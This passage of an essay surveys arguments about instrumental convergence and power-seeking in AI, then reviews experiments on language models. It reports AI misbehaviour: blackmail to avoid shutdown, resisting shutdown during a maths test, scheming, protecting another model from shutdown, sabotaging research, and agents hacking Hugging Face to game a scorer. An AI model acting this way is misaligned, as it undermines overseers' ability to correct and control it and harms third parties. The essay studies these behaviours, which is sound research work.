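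The same reasoning gives a bias towards keeping later choices open. Suppose that on each of five days somebody offers Sia a different prize. It can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait, though on the last day it has to take the prize offered. On the first day, Sia compares one prize with the best of the other four, so it waits four times in five. If it reaches the fourth day, it compares one prize with one other, so it is no more likely to wait than to take the prize.

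Gallow gives an example in which this makes Sia more likely to risk death, even though dead agents make no choices. Sia can walk away unharmed, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Suppose it can play at most two rounds, and the strengths of its desires for the outcomes all come from the same normal distribution. Walking away is then the best plan about 36% of the time, so Sia plays about 64% of the time. Its desires about worlds in which it dies are as random as the rest, and playing gives it more plans to choose from. If it could play only one round, it would play 50% of the time.

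### Why no general bias towards power follows

Like *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Gallow's paper separates the value of having something from the rationality of pursuing it. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he might fail. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions an earlier step, arguing that Bostrom also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

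Gallow argues that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. The common reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources with only minor drawbacks therefore already assumes something about the agent's desires. If the agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first will delay the milk.

Defining power as having more options also doesn't settle whether Sia would seek it. More options take more time to consider, and having more than others can cause resentment. Getting rid of people might even leave Sia with fewer options, and their resistance could make the attempt hard to predict, so the bias against leaving things to chance would count against trying.

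Gallow concludes that we need empirical work on what future systems will want, if they want anything. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), an experimental paper on a language model, similarly holds that such critiques don't remove the safety concern but do change what researchers need to show.

### Single plans and first steps

When Gallow posted a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?* online, one reader objected that his equal odds apply to complete plans, while instrumental convergence is about first steps. Suppose Sia has ten plans with equally certain results, and nine of them begin with building a better tool. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but there is a nine in ten chance that Sia will begin by building the tool.

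Gallow accepted that having more plans favours the tool, but answered that those plans may also be less predictable, which counts against them. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's example. The reader then proposed a world without chance, in which better technology makes each action change the world ten times as much without increasing the number of actions available.

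Whether that restores the bias depends on Gallow's third condition. If the values Sia assigns to different worlds are independent, larger changes lead to different worlds but not to better ones on average, so Sia has no special reason to make large changes. If Sia values similar outcomes similarly, as it would under most recognisable goals, it may need large changes to reach anything much better than what it already has. For example, a machine that likes having 1,000 paperclips will probably also like having 1,001, but Gallow's condition rules out that inference.

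Tarsney's detailed worlds also matter because different routes in them can end in the same outcome. This avoids a problem Turner had described to Filan, that in worlds without chance the tendency to survive disappears when rewards can depend on an agent's entire history.

### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events. Each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, of which there must be at least three. Following a strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. The agent values a position in the tree as much as the best lottery it can still bring about from there.

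The agent is an expected utility maximiser, with a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome. It counts as a "random agent" if we draw its utilities from a distribution with three properties:

- **Symmetric:** exchanging the utilities of different outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
- **Regular:** every range of possible assignments, however small, has some chance.
- **Almost surely non-uniform:** the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

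If two options are equally good, it picks one at random.

Tarsney's results have to hold for every distribution of utilities with the properties he assumes. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or come from a bell curve. In a choice between two options, a kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more of it as the other option, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

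### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and gives "wider" four meanings:

| Power relation | What the more powerful option offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other option offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | A range that extends beyond the other in every direction | With probability 1 |
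| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | More than half the time, but not always |

For example, suppose a robot must choose between two kitchens, and the final outcome is a cup of coffee, tea or water.

**Inclusion (Proposition 1).** The first kitchen has coffee and tea, and the second has only coffee. A robot that prefers tea goes to the first, and a robot that prefers coffee tosses a coin. If there are no ties between drinks, a random robot goes to the first kitchen three-quarters of the time. In general, adding lotteries to a set never makes the best one available worse. For any lottery outside the smaller set, some utility function also makes it better than everything inside. The same is true of all sufficiently similar utility functions, and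 regularity gives this group of functions a positive probability.

**Interiority (Proposition 2).** The second kitchen serves each of the three drinks with a chance of one-third. In the first, the robot can raise the chance of any one drink to one-half, leaving a quarter for each of the others. Every robot that isn't indifferent between all three drinks does better in the first kitchen. The proof takes the best lottery in the smaller set and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The larger set extends beyond that lottery in every direction, so it also contains the improved lottery.

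**Permuted inclusion (Proposition 3).** The first kitchen has coffee and tea, and the second has only water. Neither set includes the other, but if we relabel water as coffee, the second kitchen offers part of what the first does. By symmetry, relabelling doesn't change how likely a set is to contain the better option, so the first kitchen's extra drink can only help it. But it may not help. Tarsney's counterexample, put in terms of drinks, has these lotteries:

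| Lottery | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstairs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Downstairs, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Downstairs, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap coffee and tea, the upstairs lottery becomes the first one downstairs, so the robot has more power downstairs. But every lottery gives the same chance of water. Robots that prefer coffee go up and robots that prefer tea go down, so half go each way. The extra lottery benefits only robots that would have gone down without it.

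**Permuted interiority (Proposition 4).** Suppose the second kitchen serves water half the time, and coffee and tea a quarter of the time each. The first kitchen swaps the chances of coffee and water, and also lets the robot move a few percentage points between any two drinks. A robot that loves water still goes to the second kitchen. A robot that likes coffee and water equally would be indifferent without the adjustment, but it can do slightly better in the first kitchen by changing the chance of tea. Other robots close to indifference also choose the first kitchen. The rest split evenly by symmetry, so more robots choose the first kitchen overall.

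### Birthday candles and the price of power

Gallow had warned that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, it is obviously useful. Free birthday candles are useful too, but that doesn't lead anyone to conclude that superintelligent machines will collect them. Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary, but notes that his relations, unlike the definition Gallow criticised, don't depend on the agent's own ends. He gives two reasons to think the propositions matter.

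One is that an agent will take risks for power. Suppose that, in the interiority example, a robot heading for the better of the two kitchens has some chance of ending up with its least favourite drink. A robot that wants only coffee values a random drink at 1/3 and the better kitchen at 1/2, so it will accept any risk below one in three. A robot that is equally happy with coffee or tea values them at 2/3 and 3/4, so it will accept any risk below one in nine. An agent would take a risk for birthday candles only if it had a use for them, but Tarsney points out that every agent with non-uniform preferences will accept some risk for power in the sense of interiority.

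That is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but the acceptable risk can be extremely small. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its goals. It answers Gallow without a distribution over goals, but accepts a similar limit, conceding that knowing an incentive's direction without its size isn't enough for a prediction. Tarsney most wants to know how probable power-seeking is when success is unlikely and failure would leave the agent much worse off. He leaves that calculation to future work because it needs realistic assumptions about goals and potential losses.

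His other reason is that inclusion and interiority cover several items on the usual lists. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can still ignore it and act as it would have done, so the information never removes a lottery from its options. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If it could have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power. This argument for survival wouldn't work in Gallow's model, where a world in which Sia is dead differs from one in which it is idle, and Sia might care which one it is in.

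Tarsney calls the connection with resources a bit more tenuous, because it assumes that money or computing power helps with every goal. He also admits that inclusion and interiority will rarely hold exactly, since almost every real choice closes off some options. He compares them to free information, which economists find useful to study even though information is almost never free.

### Two positions that no measure can rank

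Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no measure can predict, for every pair of positions, which one a random agent will choose. The proof compares two positions with three drinks as the possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can remove one drink, which leaves each of the other two with a probability of 1/2. In the second, it can boost one drink to a probability of 3/5, which leaves the others with 1/5 each.

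| Agent | Utilities | Value of removing one | Value of boosting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An easily pleased agent dislikes only one drink, so it wants to remove that one, while a hard-to-please agent likes only one and wants to boost it.

The definition of a random agent doesn't specify how many agents are of each kind. If almost all are easily pleased, nearly every random agent will choose to remove a drink, and if almost all are hard to please, nearly every one will choose to boost one. Both distributions can be symmetric, and adding a tiny chance of every other assignment makes them regular. A complete ranking has to put one position above the other or call them equal, and in each case its predictions will be wrong for some distribution.

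For instance, Tarsney considers measuring power by taking every set of outcomes, finding the highest probability the agent can give it, and averaging the results. This gives about 0.69 for removing a drink and 0.65 for boosting one. The measure therefore ranks removing a drink higher, but hard-to-please agents still choose to boost one.

We can make a prediction if we assume more about the goals. Suppose the favourite drink has utility 1, the least favourite 0 and the other m. Removing a drink has expected utility (1 + m)/2 and boosting one has (3 + m)/5, so removing is better when m is above 1/3. If we draw the three utilities independently from the same uniform distribution, the middle one is equally likely to lie anywhere between the other two, so the agent removes a drink two-thirds of the time. That figure depends on the choice of distribution, as Turner and colleagues' POWER does.

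Adding more outcomes doesn't solve the problem. With 100 outcomes, the easily pleased agent gets 1 by removing its one disliked outcome and about 0.99 by boosting another. The hard-to-please agent gets about 0.01 by removing an outcome and nearly three times as much by boosting its favourite. An agent that finds most outcomes about equally good and a few exceptional mainly wants power over the exceptions, while one that finds half of them good and half bad mainly wants to ensure it gets a good one.

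### Near-absolute power

Both agents would agree on the value of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. It gives each agent a value of 1, whether that agent likes one drink or two. Absolute power includes every lottery the agent could have in any other position, so no expected utility maximiser prefers a weaker position, except to avoid the downsides of gaining absolute power. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is therefore more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining it.

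He adds that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available probabilities make only small changes in expected utility. If the robot can make any drink 97% likely, with a 1.5% chance of each of the other two, the hard-to-please robot gets an expected utility of 0.97, far more than it gets from removing or boosting a drink. The easily pleased robot gets 0.985, but it could get 1 by removing the drink it dislikes. Near-absolute power therefore greatly reduces the problem of ranking but doesn't quite remove it. Tarsney makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good.

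The consequences of failure also matter. Suppose a robot that tries for absolute power and fails gets its least favourite drink, while a robot that doesn't try gets a random drink. The hard-to-please robot should try if its chance of success is above one-third, but the easily pleased robot should try only if its chance is above two-thirds. If rivals reduce the chance to below one-third, neither will try, although both would like to have the power.

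One agent's power also doesn't have to come at the expense of another's. Gallow sees no reason to think that Sia's power and humanity's are zero-sum when power is relative to each one's ends. In Tarsney's sense, several agents can share even absolute power, as the friends ordering pizza do in his example. Tarsney leaves to future work the question of when an agent would have a convergent reason to take power from others.

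### What the stories leave out

A novelist chooses both the machine's goal and how much power it can gain, so the plot can avoid cases where the appeal of power doesn't predict what the machine will do. Williamson's humanoids are fairly easy to please in Tarsney's sense, because they would accept a great many futures as long as nobody gets hurt. Minsky's machine cares only about proving the Riemann hypothesis. Both take control of everything, so they look like two examples of the same law.

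Tarsney's account explains why the humanoids and Minsky's machine would behave alike, since near-absolute power is available to both. It also implies that they could behave differently if less power were available. If each had to choose between preventing one outcome and making another more likely, the humanoids might choose to prevent the worst accident, while Minsky's machine would choose to improve the chance of a proof. The two stories alone give no reason to expect that difference.

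## Language models: acting out stories or following incentives

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that includes both stories and arguments about ambitious machines. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of writing, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers use example conversations and reinforcement learning to turn it into a helpful assistant. If such a model resists shutdown, it may be continuing a familiar kind of story, or it may have inferred that staying on helps with its task.

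A model that is acting out stories should behave differently when experimenters change its training text or how they frame the situation, while a model that is following incentives should behave differently when it has more or less to gain by acting. These predictions overlap because characters in good stories have reasons for what they do. HAL kills to protect a mission, so a model imitating HAL might also stop resisting once its mission was complete. The most useful experiments therefore change the framing while keeping the gains the same, or change the text a model learns from.

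### Blackmail as a plot

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in tests with fictional scenarios. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the best-known test. Claude had access to emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

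*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic follow-up, quotes typical reasoning from a version in which the model's assigned goal is to serve American interests. The model wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so" and concluded that it had to act. This is Russell's argument about the coffee robot, applied to a different goal. But people have published that argument many times, so a model could also produce it by imitation.

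The test gave the model both an incentive and a plot, and the plot was partly deliberate. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The online essay *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* notes that models sometimes used blackmail when the only threat was replacement, and that explicit safety warnings didn't reliably stop them.

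Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often in runs where it wrote that the scenario was real than in runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test. One might expect the opposite if it had been playing along with an obvious drama. But a model that suspects a test may behave well because it expects to be graded. Something else could also explain the difference, because Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote and didn't control what it believed.

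Kutasov and colleagues ran a test that separates the two explanations better. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which it could sabotage research, and changed only the AI's name in the scenario. The model misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had a random name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Sabotage would have gained it the same thing under any name, so incentives alone can't explain the difference. The researchers think that under another name the model drifts away from the character that safety training gave it.

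### Anthropic blames the stories

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have left a gap. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test it worked alone with tools. They argue that the model, in a situation its safety training hadn't covered, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it predicted an AI in such a story would.

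Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version, adds that a scaled-down run of the same safety training reduced the misbehaviour only slightly before the improvement levelled off. According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic said more bluntly in public that it believed the original source of the misbehaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

To test the idea, Kutasov and colleagues generated new stories in which an AI behaves well and trained models on them. They did not write any of the stories to resemble the tests. Training on about 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour. Training on a larger mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

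This is good evidence that text about AI affects how a model acts. It is weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause. Remedies without fiction also worked. After training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advises people facing ethical dilemmas, the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to roughly 1%. To show that stories about evil machines caused the blackmail, Anthropic would have had to train a model like Claude without them, which it didn't do.

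### Training without HAL

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did remove such text, though from the training data of much smaller models. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters (their examples include HAL 9000), which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

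Tice and colleagues then asked each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. The bad answer was always an action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, that would help with many different goals. They had written synthetic documents about similar situations for only some of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad answer.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
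|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training text cut the share of bad answers by about a third on one set of questions and by nearly half on the other. But random guessing would give the bad answer 50% of the time, so the model trained on ordinary text showed no preference for power. It only chose the good answer less often than the filtered model did. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made no difference on questions that didn't match those documents.

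The experiment also doesn't show how much of the effect came from fiction. The filter removed discussion of AI in general, and the synthetic documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction. Writing by AI safety researchers, including warnings about power-seeking and informal arguments for instrumental convergence, could have contributed as much as novels did.

After post-training, the model trained with the well-behaved examples still did best. With a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. The model trained with the badly behaved examples also chose fewer bad answers than the one trained with ordinary text, which a simple theory of imitation wouldn't predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for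 post-training to correct. But when they added the bad examples only late in training, some of the harm lasted.

Each model was trained only once, and the models were too small to work as agents. The experiment also never varied what a model would gain by giving the bad answer, so it can't show whether incentives matter more than text.

### How long a motive from documents lasts

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied both the text and the incentives in one experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, with models of up to 110 billion parameters. The models had to choose one of five ships for each trade route in an invented shipping business. Some first learned from documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others from documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter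 was also the most profitable, so the examples fitted both motives.

When Baines and colleagues tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted, the model with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model with the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. The documents therefore determined which motive each model learned from the same kind of examples.

The effect was fragile. When 164 of the examples (2%) favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

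Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the charter's choice cost. As the cost rose, the model that had seen only ambiguous examples kept following the charter, but after the 2% change it followed the charter less and less. So the motive the model had learned from documents was hardly sensitive to cost until a few examples changed that.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the motive. In another model, which answered without step-by-step reasoning, the charter documents made a difference of 34% after training on examples but only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their documents persisted after reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that their rewards favoured harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas in the shipping business profit explained the rewards as well as the charter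 did. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies.

If stories affect models the way these documents do, their influence should be strongest where later training gives no guidance, which fits Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail. Elsewhere, later training should easily override it. A company that trains a model mainly to finish tasks could wipe out the influence of stories about kind robots as easily as that of stories about cruel ones.

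### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research ran a test closer to Russell's coffee robot example. As Thorstad recounts, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown and answered later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

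An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the resistance rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad therefore argues that the problem lay largely with one model. This is a fair reading of the runs with an explicit instruction, but all three models usually resisted in the original runs.

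Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a reply to Palisade's early results, suggests that it was unclear to the models which instruction mattered more. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro under several conditions, 1,000 times each. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
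|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The user says in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The user adds that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% overstates how often Gemini resisted, because the researchers also counted attempts to hand in answers early as non-compliance. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

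The last row is the most useful for separating the two explanations. LeCun had told Russell that a robot's interest in surviving ends once it has delivered the coffee, and all three models behaved that way. Shutdown was the same event during the task and after it, but it could keep them from finishing only if it came during the task. The threat of replacement, the detail that would matter most in a film, made no difference, but the researchers added it only to instructions that already produced full compliance. It might have mattered more when the instructions were unclear.

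Framing still had some effect. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance instruction and didn't comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. There were fewer failures to comply after an advance instruction, but Gemini raised this possibility in 89% of them. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a voice telling you to stop might be part of the puzzle. A model in that position could be imitating a puzzle-solver rather than a rebellious machine.

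In the comments, one reader objected that this *is* instrumental convergence. The reader argued that the models had reasoned in the way that worries people, that shutdown would stop them from finishing their task, and that explicit instructions happened to outweigh this reasoning when they were given. A defender of the study distinguished this narrow case from a general tendency toward self-preservation that a model carries from one situation to another. The reader replied that a general tendency isn't necessary, since a model can work out again that staying on is useful each time it is given a new goal.

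They then found that their argument depended on whether people could state enough limits in plain language. The defender thought that if users can give a model such limits and have it obey them, avoiding the worst long-term goals becomes fairly manageable. The reader expected people to miss some limits, because a model could find harmful means that nobody had thought to forbid. The maths test supports the defender about shutdown, but it provides no evidence about means that its designers left out.

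### Explicit goals and loyal models

*SchemeArena* (2026) varied the goal and the pressure separately and measured scheming, which roughly means pursuing a goal while hiding this from the people in charge. When the prompt contained an explicit long-term goal, four models schemed in 74% to 81% of cases. Adding pressure made little further difference, but the rates were already so high that they had little room to rise. Some scheming occurred even without a goal or pressure.

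A model that schemes more when its prompt includes a long-term goal could be following incentives, because a model without a goal has little to gain by scheming. It could also be acting out a story, because the goal indicates what sort of character the model is. A writer asked to continue a story about an AI that will stop at nothing to achieve its mission would probably expect the AI to scheme.

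Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no self-preserving sabotage when the prompt didn't stress the importance of a goal. The team added that business users hardly ever write prompts that stress a goal this way. The article also describes a Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiment that didn't stress goals either. In that experiment, Google's Gemini 3 Flash protected another model from shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of friendly dealings with that model.

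That result is hard to explain by any benefit to the model's own task. Human writing is full of loyalty between friends, so the model may have been imitating it, although the experiment didn't vary the training text to test this. The model needn't have learned such loyalty from stories about machines, since it could also have learned it from a novel about soldiers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

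In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when many of the agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined messages and private reasoning from the incident. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

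Through an oversight, the benchmark's developers had given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents tried to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many were already confident that their own task had no legitimate solution.

The agents gained access to another company's computers because it might help them pass a test. This fits the instrumental argument well, though it would be an unusual plot for a film about ambitious machines. METR attributes the later decline in activity partly to many runs ending and partly to a lack of results that would help with the scorer. Agents that wanted access for its own sake would have had less reason to scale back.

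The agents had motives besides passing the test. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought the research would be broadly useful and because they were inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own task to obtain information for the group. The sacrifice was often small, because recruiters looked for agents with little budget left for their own task, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to volunteer.

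Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to communicate or hide information. That fits much of the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the agents were willing to go so far. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded persistence, and some of the agents' comradeship may have come from human writing.

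METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks it would help to remove particular parts of the training data and see what changes. Tice and colleagues did this with small models, but nobody has reported doing it for the agents in the attack.

Other failures resemble the films even less. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer cases in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

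### Does the argument need a single goal?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticised the theoretical case for power-seeking in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He objected to what he called a hidden assumption, that AI systems are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) nonetheless describes the essay as a warning about imminent risks.

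He also worried about danger without that assumption. In *Soup of numbers and operations*, cyanbane quotes a passage in which Amodei imagines a model deciding that it is in a video game and must defeat every other player. In another example, a model develops a paranoid or violent personality in training. Amodei says these cases aren't exactly power-seeking. They are closer to a machine acting out a part, though the results could be just as bad.

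A reply on the LessWrong page *On the Adolescence of Technology* says that the single goal is a conclusion people have argued for. An agent may value many things, but if it soon has enough of most of them, it will spend nearly everything on the one it tires of most slowly. Suppose a robot's satisfaction from c units of coffee and t units of tea is

(1 − e^(−c)) + t/(1 + t)

Each term approaches 1, but the coffee term does so much faster. With 10 units to divide, the robot does best with about 3.9 of coffee and 6.1 of tea. With 1,000 units, the best split is about 14 of coffee and 986 of tea, so a very powerful robot that likes both would look obsessed with tea.

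The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a robot that adds up its satisfactions and maximises the total. It also leaves out any value that limits how the robot gets its supplies. A robot that refuses to take anything without permission will still refuse when it has more tastes or more power. Amodei's doubt is partly about whether models maximise anything so orderly, and the reply doesn't address this.

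Most of the theorems don't assume a narrow goal either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add up values across many regions, and Turner and colleagues allow any assignment of rewards to states. These theorems do assume coherence, meaning that one fixed set of values governs everything the agent does. Amodei's criticism is strongest against that assumption.

Evidence from current models partly supports him. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model's answers differed depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. In the shipping experiment, models that reasoned step by step sometimes quoted the charter but then chose profit. But a model that is inconsistent across conversations can still pursue a goal persistently within one task, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did for days.

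### Which theorems these results reach

Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorems are about optimal policies for known rewards, and nobody knows what reward function, if any, a language model pursues. Gemini's resistance to shutdown therefore doesn't confirm the theorems. Its compliance doesn't refute them either, since even an optimal agent would switch itself off under some reward functions.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem comes closer because it requires only that changing some parameter redirects the choice. A few sentences from the user did this in the maths test, and 164 examples did it in the shipping business, so language models seem to have something like the retargetability that the theorem assumes. But the theorem also predicts that most settings of the parameter lead to the larger set of outcomes. Testing this would require systematically rearranging the goals and varying how many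 outcomes survival makes available, which none of these experiments did.

The shipping experiment bears more directly on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. Krakovna said their result wasn't meant for language models, but the experiment has the structure they describe, with two motives that fit the same training examples and differ in new cases. What the models had learned earlier determined which motive they adopted about nine times in ten, whereas a random choice would have produced each motive about half the time.

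The pretraining results raise a similar problem for Gallow's and Tarsney's use of agents with randomly chosen goals. If a model learns from many stories in which machines resist shutdown and few in which they accept it, Tarsney's assumption of symmetry between outcomes fails. Tice and colleagues' results with examples of well-behaved AI show that developers can also shift a model's goals in the opposite direction. Thorstad described a similar influence in people when he explained that he helps old ladies across the street because of his upbringing.

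The Hugging Face attack resembles Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model in that the agents targeted Hugging Face because it had something they thought they could use, not because it had obstructed them. But the agents' written reasoning showed some concern for right and wrong, and their search for access was far from optimal. The closest match is the theorem about an agent that cares about a region but still takes from it when the gain elsewhere is large enough. That theorem doesn't explain why the agents cared so much less about Hugging Face than about a test score.
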